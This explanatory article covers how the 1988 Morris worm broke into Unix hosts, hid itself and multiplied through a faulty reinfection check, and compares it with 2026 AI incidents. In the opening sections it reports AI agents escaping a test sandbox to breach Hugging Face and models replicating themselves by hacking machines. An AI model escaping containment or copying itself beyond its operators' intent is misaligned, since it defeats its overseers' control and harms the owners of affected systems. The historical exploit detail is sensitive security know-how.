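# The 1988 Morris worm and the comparison with runaway AI replication

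## What was the internet of 1988, and what is a computer worm?

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a program now known as the Morris worm onto the internet from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The program broke into other computers through software flaws and weak passwords and started a copy of itself on each one, which spread in turn. It multiplied far faster than Morris had planned. By the next day it had infected between 1,000 and 6,000 machines, according to various estimates, and had slowed many of them until they were unusable. A jury later convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law of 1986.

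Commentators on AI returned to the Morris worm in 2026. That July, AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools so that it can take many steps towards a task; a sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems.) Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, called the breach a "watershed moment" similar to the 1988 worm, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the law that convicted Morris, since the worm "was also an experiment that escaped the lab". *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the think tank Foundation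 for American Innovation, argues that the useful part of the precedent is the aftermath, when a fairly mild shock pushed people to build an emergency-response organisation. A month before the breach, a security expert quoted in Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares* (2026) had likened a new AI-driven worm to Morris's as a wake-up call for the industry.

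Schneier's comparison is about legal responsibility, the think tank's is about institutions, and the one in Fortune is about code that spreads by itself. Someone could accept any one of them and reject the others, but judging them requires some knowledge of the network the worm entered.

### The network

The internet of 1988 had about 60,000 hosts, or computers connected to the network. The number comes from the work of Mark Lottor at the research institute SRI International, who wrote a program to count the machines in the network's directory of names. Lottor (1992), in *Internet Growth (1981-1991)*, gives 33,000 hosts for July 1988, 56,000 for October and 80,000 for January 1989. Some of that growth may reflect better counting, because bugs in the directory software had spoiled earlier surveys. Lottor regarded the totals as minimums, since some sites refused the query and others never listed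 all their machines.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, gives the fullest description of the network in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989). The internet joined more than 500 separately run networks, up from about 50 at the end of 1983. The oldest was Arpanet, which a research agency of the Defense Department set up in 1969. Milnet carried unclassified military traffic. NSFnet, a newer network paid for by the National Science Foundation, linked six supercomputing centres and, through regional networks, about 290 campuses. Classified systems were physically separate from all of these. Perhaps half a million people had access, most of them researchers, and they used it mainly for email, moving files and running jobs on distant supercomputers. Some companies took part, but Azhar (2026) notes in *AI doesn’t need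 a mind to run amok* that the World Wide Web did not yet exist and the network did not reach most businesses and households.

Nobody ran the internet of 1988 as a whole. Each network had its own operations centre, and each site was responsible for the security of its own hosts. The University of California at Berkeley alone had more than 2,000 hosts. An official of the Defense Department's research agency told GAO that this arrangement had given the internet the flexibility to grow. It also left security to whoever administered each machine, often a scientist who did the job part-time alongside research. Users from universities, government and industry told GAO that these administrators were frequently not very concerned with security and varied widely in technical skill.

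The hosts' software varied much less than their management. A Berkeley researcher estimated that about three quarters of the hosts ran some version of Unix, an operating system first written at Bell Labs. Many ran Berkeley's version or a commercial system based on it. A flaw in one Berkeley program was therefore likely to be present at hundreds of otherwise unrelated sites.

Accounts of the period stress how much people on the internet relied on personal acquaintance. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989), a retrospective written for the network's own technical series, describes an "old boy network" of Unix experts in which anyone with a question asked a friend, who either knew the answer or knew whom to ask. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis of the worm by two members of the MIT team that took it apart, has an example in a footnote. Two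 Berkeley programmers reported that the only way to get messages quickly through one important mailing list was to telephone Mark Lottor, who counted the hosts, and ask him to push the queue through by hand.

The Foundation for American Innovation describes the people who fought the worm as mostly strangers to one another, but credits the rescue to a handful who had each other's phone numbers. These can both be true, since a few dozen Unix specialists at the large centres could have known one another well while the people in charge of most of the 60,000 hosts knew none of them.

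### Four pieces of Unix

The story of the worm depends on a few features of Unix, all of them ordinary at the time.

When the operating system starts a program stored on disk, the running instance is called a *process*. One program can run as many processes at once, and a process can split into two, which Unix programmers call forking. All the processes on a machine share its processor and memory, and the system tracks them in a table of limited size, so too many processes will slow the machine down and may stop it. Each process has the rights of a user account. The root account can do anything on the machine, while other accounts can do much less.

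A *daemon* is a process that runs in the background and waits for requests, often from other computers. Two daemons matter here. Sendmail accepts incoming electronic mail and passes it on. Fingerd accepts a single line of text, usually a user's name, and sends back public details such as the person's full name and telephone number. Such daemons have to accept requests from people who have no account on the machine, since a mail program that refused their messages would be of little use. As a result, a mistake in a daemon is exposed to every other host on the network.

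Another weakness was the Unix *password file*, which any user of the machine could read because many everyday programs needed other information in it. When a user chose a password, the system used it as a key to encrypt a block of zeros repeatedly, then stored the result in the file. At each login it repeated the calculation and compared the two results. There was no practical way to work backwards from the stored result to the password. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) explains that an intruder who can read the file can instead run the same calculation on a list of likely words and look for a match, without attempting to log in. Eichin and Rochlis add that these guesses leave no trace in the security logs. Some versions of Unix had already moved the scrambled passwords to a separate "shadow" file that only administrators could read, but the versions the worm attacked had not.

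The last piece is the *trusted host*, a computer whose users could log in to another computer without a password. An administrator could list trusted hosts for a whole machine, and users could keep similar lists for their own accounts. GAO calls this a convenience, not a software hole, and it saved a lot of typing on local networks where people moved between machines all day. Eichin and Rochlis point to two defects. The system recognised a remote computer only by its network address, which an attacker could often forge. It also checked the machine instead of the person, so access stayed open even when the user was away. Because trust was often mutual, a list of the computers that could enter a host was also a fair guide to the computers that the host could enter.

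### Worm and virus

A worm is a program that runs on its own and sends working copies of itself to other computers. A virus is code that inserts itself into another program and runs only when that program runs. Within weeks of the outbreak, Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, set out essentially these definitions and concluded in *The Internet Worm Program* (1988) that Morris's program was "clearly a worm". The word comes from John Brunner's science fiction novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which programs called tapeworms travel from computer to computer. Researchers at Xerox later borrowed the name for their own experimental programs.

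A virus of the 1980s typically spread when somebody copied an infected program and ran it on another machine, so its speed depended on human habits. A worm spreads without human help, and its speed depends on how quickly it finds machines it can enter, which is why the Morris worm could cross the United States in an evening.

The analysts of 1988 did not all call the program a worm. Eichin and Rochlis preferred "virus" because they compared the running process to a biological cell. The program got in through a daemon and tricked it into starting a hostile process, much as a virus uses a cell's machinery to reproduce itself. Spafford replied that computer professionals should not need biology to understand their own vocabulary, and that the way a program spreads should decide its name. GAO also wrote "virus", following popular usage, while Reynolds wrote "worm".

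### Robert Tappan Morris

Morris, born in 1965, took his first degree at Harvard and began a doctorate at Cornell in 1988. His father, also Robert Morris, had helped to design Unix at Bell Labs and had worked on its password protection. Spafford refers readers to a 1979 paper by the elder Morris for an explanation of how Unix scrambled passwords. By 1988 the father was chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, the National Security Agency's computer security arm. Six days after his son released the worm, the centre held a meeting where experts from universities and government reviewed what had happened. The younger Morris eventually finished his doctorate at Harvard and became a professor at MIT.

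### Whether, how fast and where

Two terms connect the worm with present-day AI. *Autonomous replication* means that an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. A language model would do this by copying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a machine powerful enough to run it and starting the model there. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports an experiment in which AI models did this by hacking vulnerable machines. *Runaway replication* means that a program, whether or not it is an AI, keeps copying itself beyond the number or the places its author intended. An AI system that made one copy of itself on a designated test machine and then stopped would have replicated autonomously without running away.

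A program can exceed its author's intent in whether it copies itself, how fast it does so (and therefore how many copies are running at a given moment), and which computers it reaches or acts on. Discussions of the worm often blur these three things.

The Morris worm copied itself as its author intended, but Eichin and Rochlis write that it spread much more quickly than he expected, and that people noticed it for that reason. The number of copies could be much larger than the number of infected hosts, because a single host could run many copies at once. Suppose the worm reached 3,000 hosts. With one copy on each, there would be 3,000 extra processes across the whole internet, and few users would notice them. With fifty copies on each, there would be 150,000, and the same 3,000 machines would be seriously overloaded even though the worm had not reached any new hosts.

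Whether the worm spread only where it was supposed to is harder to judge, because an author's intention and an owner's permission are different standards. Morris had no permission to run his program on almost any of the computers it entered. But the code contained no list of allowed networks, and Eichin and Rochlis found that it made no distinction between the military Milnet and the research Arpanet. Only the type of machine limited its spread, since it ran on Sun-3 workstations and on VAX computers with Berkeley Unix, but on no other type that it commonly encountered. As far as the code shows, Morris designed the worm to spread widely.

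Hugging Face's summary of the 2026 incident, quoted by Schneier on Security, describes an agent that left its sandbox, took over an outside machine as a base and broke into the company from there. It does not mention a growing population of copies. If the summary is right, the agent acted where its operators did not intend, whereas the worm multiplied faster than Morris intended. Research on autonomous replication is mainly concerned with a third possible case, in which an AI system given an unrelated task puts a single copy of its weights on an outside computer. Even if this happened slowly, the developer would have intended neither the copying nor its location.

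## How did the worm break into computers and copy itself?

The worm consisted of two programs. The main program searched for other hosts, broke into them and guessed passwords. The other, a short program called a *bootstrap*, only fetched the main one. Some analysts called it the "grappling hook". The bootstrap travelled as 99 lines of text in C, the usual programming language of Unix. The receiving host had to compile this text, or translate it into instructions for its own processor, before the program could run. The main program travelled already compiled, in one version for VAX computers and another for Sun-3 workstations. It was much longer than the bootstrap. The C version that programmers reconstructed after the outbreak had more than 3,200 lines, including comments, according to Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm*.

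### One infection from start to finish

Each copy of the worm began by building a list of targets. It took the addresses of gateways, the machines that join one network to another, from its own machine's routing information. It found more names in the lists of trusted hosts and in the files that listed forwarding addresses for users' mail. It attacked gateways first, then hosts named in the files, and then random addresses. The copy shuffled its lists, so two copies on the same machine would probably attack different hosts. It ended each round of attacks after the first success.

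When B's turn came, the copy on A tried up to three routes in a fixed order: a trusted login, the finger daemon and the mail daemon. Each could make B run a shell, the Unix program that reads commands and carries them out. The copy on A used the shell to send B the text of the bootstrap and have B compile it. B then started the bootstrap with A's network address, the number of a channel on which A was listening, and a random number.

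The bootstrap connected back to A and returned the random number. If the number was wrong, A closed the connection, perhaps to stop investigators from collecting the worm's files by posing as a new victim. If it was right, A sent three files: the VAX version, the Sun version and the text of the bootstrap, which B would need to infect others. The copy on A never checked what type of machine B was. It had B combine one version with B's own system libraries to make a program, and if that program would not run, it tried the other version.

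Once a version ran, the new copy read the three files into memory, deleted them from B's disk and shut down the process that had started it. It then built its own list of targets and began attacking them.

Because the worm sent its bootstrap as text, the bootstrap could run on many kinds of Unix machine. Eichin and Rochlis found that it ran on some that were neither VAXes nor Suns, and slowed them down even though the main program could not start there. Adding support for a third machine type would have required only one more compiled file. Spafford (1989), in *The Internet Worm*, notes that the bootstrap had room for 20 files but used only three, which led people to wonder whether Morris had planned a larger version.

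### The routes in

Sendmail, the mail daemon, can deliver a message to a program instead of a mailbox, such as a program that sends automatic holiday replies. Normally only the recipient can arrange this. But sendmail also had a debugging mode for testers, which let a sender on any other host give commands in place of the recipient's name. The worm switched this mode on and supplied commands that passed the body of the message, which contained the bootstrap, to a shell. Many administrators left debugging available because sendmail was hard to configure, and Sun shipped its software with debugging enabled. According to Eichin and Rochlis, several people had told Berkeley about the problem during an earlier release of its Unix, but the next release still had debugging enabled.

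The attack on the finger daemon used a buffer overflow. The daemon set aside 512 bytes of memory for the line of text it expected, and read the line with a standard routine that did not check its length. The worm sent 536 bytes. The extra 24 spilled into the neighbouring memory, where the computer kept the address of the instruction to run when the current routine finished. They replaced that address with one pointing into the worm's message, which contained a few machine instructions. When the routine finished, the computer ran those instructions, which turned the daemon into a shell under the worm's control.

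Spafford writes that experienced programmers knew such routines were dangerous but kept using them. In May 1988, students at the University of California at Santa Cruz apparently broke into a system through a similar bug in a different finger daemon. Seeley reports that the administrator there noticed the same weakness in Berkeley's version and wrote to Berkeley, but nobody there appreciated how serious it was.

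To use a trusted login, the copy on A requested a login to B under the account it was already using, and B accepted if it trusted that account on A. Many sites had disabled trusted logins for the special accounts that daemons used. The worm could reach more hosts if it guessed a user's password. The copy looked in that user's files for other hosts where the person had an account, and tried the same password there, since people often reused them. If that failed, it used the password to act as that user on A, and then tried a trusted login to the other host.

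### Guessing passwords

The worm guessed passwords in stages, starting with the most likely. It collected the account names and scrambled passwords from the password file, then tried the obvious choices for each user: no password, the account name, the account name doubled or reversed, and the user's own names. Seeley cites an earlier survey of over 100 password files in which the account name and a couple of variations matched 8 to 30 per cent of passwords.

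The worm next tried a built-in list of 432 words in random order. Most were English words or proper names, such as "beethoven", "wombat" and "password". Seeley thought the worm's author had probably compiled the list by cracking stolen password files. Finally, the worm tried words from the host's spelling dictionary, which had 24,474 words in Berkeley's Unix.

The worm carried its own version of the Unix password calculation, which ran more than nine times as fast as the standard one. On a VAX at the University of Utah, it cut the time to test one word against all 271 accounts from 54 seconds to less than 6. Testing all 432 words at that speed would take about 43 minutes, but Seeley estimated at least nine hours because each copy tried only two words per pass through its main loop and then waited about two and a half minutes for contact from other copies.

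Trying every word in the spelling dictionary would have taken about four weeks. According to GAO, most sites were free of the worm after two days, so no copy there can have got far into the dictionary. Nearly all the passwords the worm broke must have come from the obvious guesses and the built-in list. Some sites told Spafford that the worm's approach had quickly broken more than half of their passwords.

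### How it hid

An administrator who listed the processes on an infected host saw the worm's copies under the name "sh", the name of the ordinary Unix shell. Each copy took this name when it started and erased the record of how it had been launched. About every three minutes it forked and the older process quit. This changed the process number and was meant to keep any single process from building up a suspicious amount of running time, but Spafford and colleagues at Purdue still saw copies that had used more than 600 seconds of processor time. Forking also reset the worm's scheduling priority, which Unix lowers for long-running processes.

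Other measures made the program harder to study. Each copy stopped Unix from saving the contents of its memory if it crashed, a record that investigators could have examined. Morris had also scrambled the text inside the program, such as the names of the files it read, by flipping the same bits in every character. Eichin and Rochlis considered this a weak method that did not delay analysts for long. They were astonished that many internal routines still had meaningful names. For example, the routine that chose between the password-guessing stages was called "cracksome".

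The worm left other traces too. Before some attacks it opened and immediately closed a test connection to the target, which many hosts logged as an error. If a new copy took more than 30 seconds to compile, the worm left its files behind. One machine at Utah collected 86 sets of these files in five and a half hours.

### What it did not do

The worm deleted only files that it had brought with it, changed no existing programs and left nothing behind to cause damage later, although many people feared that it was altering or destroying files while they looked for a cure. It did not send the passwords it guessed to anyone or pass them on to new copies of itself.

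One routine seemed to be designed to report to somebody. About one time in fifteen, it tried to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley, but a programming error prevented anything from being sent. The byte had no set value, so it could not have carried a password. Spafford suspected that the routine was a decoy to throw suspicion on people at Berkeley, but acknowledged that Morris might have meant to run a monitoring program there.

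The worm also treated the root account like any other if it guessed root's password. Root can act as every user in turn, so the worm could have tried all of their trusted logins without guessing another password. Some people suggested to Spafford that Morris had held back on purpose, but Spafford found it hard to believe that Morris would have thought of something so useful and left it out.

The worm's method was dangerous because access to an ordinary account was enough to delete that user's files. GAO concluded that a few changes to the program could have led to widespread damage and exposed private information.

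### Mistakes that held it back

Because the worm could run on only two types of machine, some sites had no infections. At Ohio State University, every host that the worm could have found was of another type. Spafford lists several other makes of Unix computer then on the network, and mentions a report that a different compiler setting would have let the worm run on more Suns.

The finger attack was narrower still, because it worked only on VAXes. The Sun version of the daemon had the same flaw, but Morris had written the overflow for VAXes, and on a Sun it merely crashed the daemon. To find out how hard a Sun attack was to write, Spafford asked three Purdue graduate students, Shawn Ostermann, Steve Chapin and Jim Griffioen, to write one, and they finished in under three hours. Morris clearly had access to Suns, since the worm included a Sun version of the main program, and Spafford had heard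 second-hand that Morris had known about the flaw for more than a year. Spafford therefore thought Morris might not have known how to write the Sun attack, and wondered whether someone else had written the VAX one. Seeley had a simpler guess, that Morris had the source code for the VAX software but not for Sun's.

The worm was also poor at finding addresses. Eichin and Rochlis point out that it never consulted the internet's directory of names, which could have supplied lists of real hosts, often with the type of machine. The routine for attacking made-up addresses stopped whenever an address belonged to a network directly connected to the host, so it failed on local networks. When the MIT team ran the worm on test machines, they never saw it attack a made-up address anywhere. Seeley thought the local bug mattered little, because the files listing trusted hosts already named nearly all the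 local machines.

Mail infections often failed because the attacking copy waited only two minutes for the bootstrap to connect back, while busy sites held incoming mail in a queue and processed it every 30 to 90 minutes. If the queue ran every half hour, a message arriving at a random moment had about one chance in fifteen of being processed in time. Otherwise the bootstrap started too late, could not connect and quit. The attacking copy then marked the host as immune for up to 12 hours. Other copies did not have that record and could try again, and one site at Utah received nearly 150 mail attacks in a day.

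### How good was the code?

Spafford judged the code mediocre and possibly poor. Some routines received the wrong number of arguments, others were never used, and many did not check whether requests to the operating system had succeeded. The worm kept its data in long lists that it searched from end to end, and it kept guessing passwords it had already found. The code for fast password calculation was much better, and Spafford suspected that another programmer had written it. Spafford could think of several dozen people who could write a cleaner and more virulent worm, and described its author as "clever but not particularly gifted". A Cornell commission also concluded that the program was not the work of a genius, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*.

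That verdict fits some parts of the program better than others. Eichin and Rochlis called the bootstrap robust and fairly portable, and Spafford also admired its design. The worm could spread despite a lot of bad code elsewhere, because it needed only one of its routes to work on a given host, and a failed attack delayed it by a few minutes at most before it moved on to another target. Mistakes in the routes of entry therefore slowed the worm without stopping it, but it multiplied faster because of mistakes in the reinfection check.

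## Why did the worm multiply faster than its author planned?

Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without drawing attention, so he needed to limit the number of copies on each host. He included a reinfection check, a routine that was meant to find another copy on the same host and make one of the two quit. The check failed in several ways, and it worked worst on the hosts that had the most copies.

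### The check, step by step

A new copy did not run the check straight away. According to Seeley, it first tried to infect at least one other host. Then it went through these steps:

1. It drew a random number, and one time in seven it skipped the rest of the check for good.
2. Otherwise it tried to connect to port 23357 on its own host. (A port is a numbered channel for network traffic.)
3. If no copy was listening on that port, the newcomer took it over and became the listener.
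4. If a copy was listening, the two exchanged fixed numbers built into the program, as proof that both were genuine copies of the worm.
5. Each then sent the other a random number and added the two together. If the sum was even, the newcomer set a flag called "pleasequit" in its own memory. If the sum was odd, the listener set its flag and stopped listening.
6. A newcomer that won this toss waited five seconds and then became the new listener.

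Eichin and Rochlis agree with Spafford that the new worm lost if the sum was even. Seeley says it lost if the sum was odd, but the two worms had an equal chance of losing in both versions.

A listening copy of the worm could answer new copies only when it paused its other work. It could do so during the two and a half minutes it waited in each pass through its main loop, and Morris put shorter pauses in many other places so that new copies would not wait long.

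If all this had worked, each infected host would have had one listener, and every new copy that ran the check would have either quit or replaced it. Only the copies that skipped the check, which Spafford called "immortal", would have piled up. They never listened on the port, so no later copy could find and replace them, and they ran until somebody killed them or the host shut down.

### How copies escaped the check

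Morris probably included the one-in-seven rule, as Spafford thought, to guard against fake copies of the worm. Without the rule, an administrator could have written a small program that listened on the port, posed as a copy of the worm and made every new copy quit.

Errors produced more immortal copies. If a reply failed to arrive or the identifying number was wrong, the new copy abandoned the check and kept running without listening for other copies. This also made sense as a defence against impostors, but a genuine copy that was slow to reply had the same effect as a fake one.

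Copies that started at nearly the same time could defeat the check too. Suppose five copies reached a clean host together and all ran the check. Each would look for a listener, find none and try to take the port. One would succeed, and the other four would get an error and become immortal. Eichin and Rochlis found that, in most cases, copies only had to start within 5 to 20 seconds of each other for this to happen.

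Newcomers could become immortal even when a listener was already running. Up to ten could queue on the port while the listener was busy. If the listener lost a toss, it closed the port, and the newcomers still in the queue lost their connections and became immortal. With five newcomers in the queue and a fair toss each time, about three would become immortal on average, whereas the one-in-seven rule alone would have made fewer than one of the five immortal.

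The exchange was more likely to fail on overloaded hosts because it had time limits. A newcomer waited up to 300 seconds for the listener's identifying number and ten seconds for its random number. The listener allowed ten seconds for each of the newcomer's replies. On a machine where dozens of processes shared one processor, ten seconds could easily pass without a reply, especially since every new infection also ran the compiler.

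Even the 300-second limit could run out before the worm already on a host answered a newcomer. Spafford found a mistake in the routine that tried obvious passwords, such as the user's name. Morris had evidently meant the routine to pause after every ten accounts, but its counter never advanced, so the worm didn't answer newcomers until it had tried every account on the host. The other analysts describe the routine as working through 50 accounts at a time, which seems to have been the intention. On the University of Utah's main computer, one guess for every account took nearly six seconds, so five or six guesses per account would have taken about half a minute on an idle machine. With 16 jobs sharing the processor, they would have taken about eight minutes, long enough for a newcomer that arrived early in the routine to stop waiting and become immortal.

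Because a host with many copies replied slowly, more newcomers became immortal and slowed it further. Orman (2003) notes in the review *The Morris Worm* that the worm became less able to limit itself as infections increased, and that a hundred or more copies could be running on one machine. Eichin and Rochlis saw the faults both in the code and in a test using a separate program that performed only the checking and listening.

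### Losing copies kept working

A copy that lost the toss did not quit immediately. It checked its quit flag only at the end of each pass through the main loop, and quit only if it had by then tried more than ten words from its built-in password list. Before it reached that list, it had to read the host's system files and try the obvious passwords on every account.

Seeley calculated that all this took at least seven passes, with 15.5 minutes of waiting plus some running time. In that time a copy attacked at least eight hosts and tried about 18 passwords on each account. Every copy did at least this much, whether it won or lost. An older copy that lost could quit at the end of its current pass, but only because it had already done this minimum.

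One early proposal for stopping the worm was to alter a host's system libraries, which went into each new copy, so that they set the "pleasequit" flag in advance. Every new copy on that host would then start out marked to quit. Eichin and Rochlis found that this was simple and convenient but did almost nothing to stop the worm.

The worm also kept returning to hosts it had already infected. Each copy kept a list of the hosts it had infected so that it would not attack them again, but it did not pass this list on. When a copy on host A infected host B, the new copy on B had no record that A was already infected. If the two hosts trusted each other, A was an obvious target. Seeley describes new copies as constantly trying to reinfect the host they had come from, as well as one another's hosts.

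After 12 hours, each copy of the worm also deleted its list entries for hosts that it had infected or found immune, apparently in case some of its failures had been due to machines or networks that were temporarily down. Spafford points out that a single copy could therefore reinfect the same hosts every 12 hours. This cannot explain how fast the worm multiplied on the first night, since Utah's main computer became unusable 77 minutes after the worm arrived. But the failure to pass the list on to new copies mattered from the first few minutes.

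Extra copies on one host also increased the attacks on other hosts, because the copies tended to choose different targets. Eichin and Rochlis thought a host might spread the worm at a rate roughly proportional to the number of copies it was running.

### Every seventh "yes"?

Many retellings give the simpler account of the check found in *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld Morris's conviction. According to the court, Morris designed the worm to check whether each computer already had a copy, and to copy itself there if the computer answered "no". If the computer answered "yes", the worm copied itself only every seventh time, in case administrators had programmed their machines to give a false "yes". eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001) repeats this account and calls the one-in-seven ratio "a fatal design flaw".

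The code that programmers reconstructed after the outbreak works differently. A new copy of the worm was already running on the host when it checked for an older one, so finding one could not stop the worm from copying itself there. Before the check, the new copy drew a random number that gave it a one-in-seven chance of becoming immortal. The program kept no count of the check results, so seven new copies in a row might include no immortal ones or several. When a check did find an older copy, the two had equal chances of losing the toss that decided which would quit.

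The court's account gives the right long-run total if the check works perfectly. Of every seven new copies reaching a host with a listener, on average one would skip the check, three would lose and quit, and three would win and replace the listener, for a net gain of one lasting copy. But the account leaves out errors in the check, copies that started almost simultaneously, and the quarter of an hour or more during which losing copies kept attacking other hosts.

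The Second Circuit found that Morris had underestimated how often the worm would try to enter a computer it had already infected. He had also relied on ordinary shutdowns, which typically happened every week or two, to kill the copies that built up on a computer.

### Growth on local networks

Two remarks about local networks in Spafford's report seem to conflict. Spafford attributes part of the overload to a routine for attacking nearby hosts. A copy ran this routine whenever its other attacks infected nothing new, so it would probably infect another local host on every pass, and the number of copies on the network could grow exponentially. But he also writes that an error stopped the worm from infecting hosts on a local network at all.

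The error was in the same routine that Spafford blamed for the growth. That routine relied on made-up addresses, but Spafford acknowledges in a footnote that the worm never infected local hosts this way, so those addresses cannot have caused the overload.

The worm did spread rapidly within local networks, but it did so by using files that listed trusted hosts and mail-forwarding addresses. At MIT's Statistics Center, it entered one Sun workstation through a guest account with a weak password and then spread to every host in the centre. Eichin and Rochlis report that staff spent some time trying to remove it, but their machines kept reinfecting one another. Spafford's statement that the worm could not infect local hosts is true only of the addresses it generated.

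### A toy model of the growth

Seeley hoped to simulate the check to learn more about what Morris had intended. The much cruder model below can show why a one-in-seven rule was too weak. It uses an invented copying rate and does not reconstruct the outbreak.

Let N be the number of copies running, b the number of new copies that each one starts per minute, and p the fraction of new copies that survive the check. If the losers quit at once, then:

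dN/dt = pbN

The number of copies grows exponentially at the rate pb, and it doubles every 0.69/(pb) minutes.

Suppose that each copy starts a new one every five minutes, so b = 0.2. This pace is plausible because each pass through the main loop included two and a half minutes of waiting, plus time for attacks and password guessing. Without the check, p = 1 and the number of copies doubles about every 3.5 minutes. With p = 1/7, it doubles about every 24 minutes. A single copy would become 6,000 in about 44 minutes without the check and in about five hours with it. The check makes growth seven times slower, but it is still exponential and has no upper limit.

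For growth to stop, copies must die at least as fast as new ones survive. Let d be the fraction of copies that die each minute for other reasons, such as shutdowns:

dN/dt = (pb − d)N

The number of copies now falls only if pb is less than d. Morris was counting on shutdowns, and one shutdown a week makes d about 0.0001 per minute. In the example, pb is about 0.029, nearly 300 times as large. With one new copy in seven surviving, weekly shutdowns would have stopped the growth only if each copy started fewer than one new copy a day. If each copy started one every five minutes, shutdowns would have stopped the growth only if fewer than one new copy in 2,000 survived the check.

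So far the model is too generous to the check, because real losers did not quit at once. Suppose instead that no copy ever survives the check (p = 0), but that each one runs for L = 15.5 minutes before it quits and starts a new copy every five minutes until then. It will start about three copies in its lifetime, so the number still grows. The growth rate r is the positive solution of:

r = b(1 − e^(−rL))

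With these values, the number of copies doubles every 3.7 minutes, almost as fast as with no check. This would explain why setting the flag in advance had so little effect.

At this pace of copying, the delay before quitting does far more harm than the one-in-seven rule. If copying were slower, the rule would do more harm than the delay. For example, if each copy started a new one only every 20 minutes, a copy that quit after 15.5 minutes would start fewer than one new copy on average, so growth would depend on the copies that the rule made immortal.

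The model leaves out several things that slowed the real worm. The number of vulnerable hosts was finite, and each could run only a limited number of processes. A copy did not return to a host it had infected until it cleared its list, so it could run out of targets, although each new copy started with a fresh list. Overloaded machines ran every copy more slowly, and administrators killed copies and disconnected hosts. On the other hand, the model keeps p constant, but more copies survived the check as hosts became overloaded.

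### One evening at Utah

Seeley published a log of what happened to the University of Utah computer science department's main computer, a VAX 8600, on the evening of 2 November. Its main measure is the load average, the average number of jobs waiting to run over the previous minute. At about 9 p.m. the load average was normally between 0.5 and 2. A load of 5 noticeably slowed the machine's responses, and a load above 20 slowed them drastically.

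| Pacific time | Minutes after infection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20:49 | 0 | The worm infects the computer |
| 21:21 | 32 | Load average reaches 5 |
| 21:41 | 52 | Load average reaches 7 |
| 22:01 | 72 | Load average reaches 16 |
| 22:06 | 77 | The machine reaches its limit of 100 runnable processes and is unusable |
| 22:20 | 91 | Jeff Forys, of the Utah staff, kills the copies |
| 22:41 | 112 | Reinfection brings the load average to 27 |
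| 22:49 | 120 | Forys shuts the machine down |
| 23:21 | 152 | Load average reaches 37 although Forys keeps killing copies |

Between 21:21 and 22:01 the load average rose from 5 to 16, equivalent to doubling about every 24 minutes. The toy model gives the same figure for p = 1/7, but only by coincidence, since its copying rate is invented. The load average is also a poor count of copies, because it leaves out sleeping copies and includes the users' own work and the compilers that ran with each attempted infection.

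The load also rose faster as time went on. It went from 5 to 7 in the first 20 minutes of that period, then more than doubled in the next 20. Growth would have sped up like this if overload was weakening the check, or if a growing number of infected neighbours were attacking the machine, and the two causes can't be separated using the log. The slow start fits Seeley's view that the check slowed the infection enough for early copies to go undetected.

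The load took 72 minutes to reach 16 after the first infection, but only 21 minutes to reach 27 after Forys killed the copies. By then the worm had also infected the department's clusters of Sun workstations, so there were probably many more copies nearby to attack the machine. A newly cleaned host also had no listener, so if several copies arrived within seconds of each other, all but one of those that ran the check would become immortal.

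Seeley writes that restarted computers were overloaded again within minutes. Morris had expected shutdowns to limit the number of copies, but a shutdown cleared only one host, and infected neighbours could soon reinfect it. Shutdowns every week or two could have kept the number down only if reinfection had been rare.

### Overload gave the worm away

Some machines failed completely when they ran out of memory or process table entries. Most people who discovered the worm that night noticed that their computers had slowed down. Peter Yee, then a student at Berkeley, told eWeek that people there noticed the machines "getting slower and slower". At the MIT Media Lab, Pascal Chesnais spotted the worm after ten in the evening but thought it was one of the lab's own programs running out of control. The staff killed the processes, and everything seemed normal again. They went out for dinner and only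 afterwards worked out that the program was coming in by email.

People would probably not have noticed the worm so soon from its less obvious traces alone. Its test connections left an error message in many hosts' logs, but the Media Lab's log already contained nine such messages from the eight days before the outbreak. Eichin and Rochlis assumed that these came from ordinary connections that had closed too early, so a few more might easily have gone unnoticed. They also thought the worm disguised itself well enough that even a diligent system manager would probably have overlooked a large number of short-lived shell processes.

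Spafford attributed both the disruption and the worm's early discovery to its exponential growth on some networks and to the fact that copies carried no history. Eichin and Rochlis called the flaws in the reinfection check critical to the worm's "failure", because reinfection raised the load on many machines until people noticed the worm and fought back.

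## How was the worm stopped, and how much harm did it do?

Programmers at a handful of universities took about a day to work out how to stop the worm, and most sites were free of it by Friday evening, two days after it appeared. All times here are Eastern. The accounts sometimes differ by a few minutes because clocks on different machines disagreed, and sometimes by exactly three hours because people in California often recorded Pacific time.

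### The first night

Sources differ on when Morris released the worm. Gene Myers of the National Computer Security Center found tests of the mail attack in Cornell's mail logs from 19 October onwards. According to Eichin and Rochlis, the logs showed a launch or a last test at 5:01 p.m. on 2 November, and an infection of a second Cornell machine three minutes later. Spafford places the worm on a public machine at MIT at about 6 p.m. and thinks this may have been the real start. The FBI's thirtieth-anniversary article gives a release time of about 8:30 p.m. A test at Cornell followed by a later release at MIT would explain the Cornell logs, but not a report that an infected computer in Pittsburgh had reached one at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, by 6:30 p.m. Another investigator, however, put the RAND infection at 9 p.m. or soon after.

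The worm had reached Stanford by 9 p.m. Soon after 10 p.m., Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley at Berkeley noticed an unusual load on a gateway machine. By 11:40 p.m., people there knew the program was coming in through mail and trusted logins, and they began to shut down other network services as a precaution. Princeton's main computer was infected at 12:21 a.m. and crashed.

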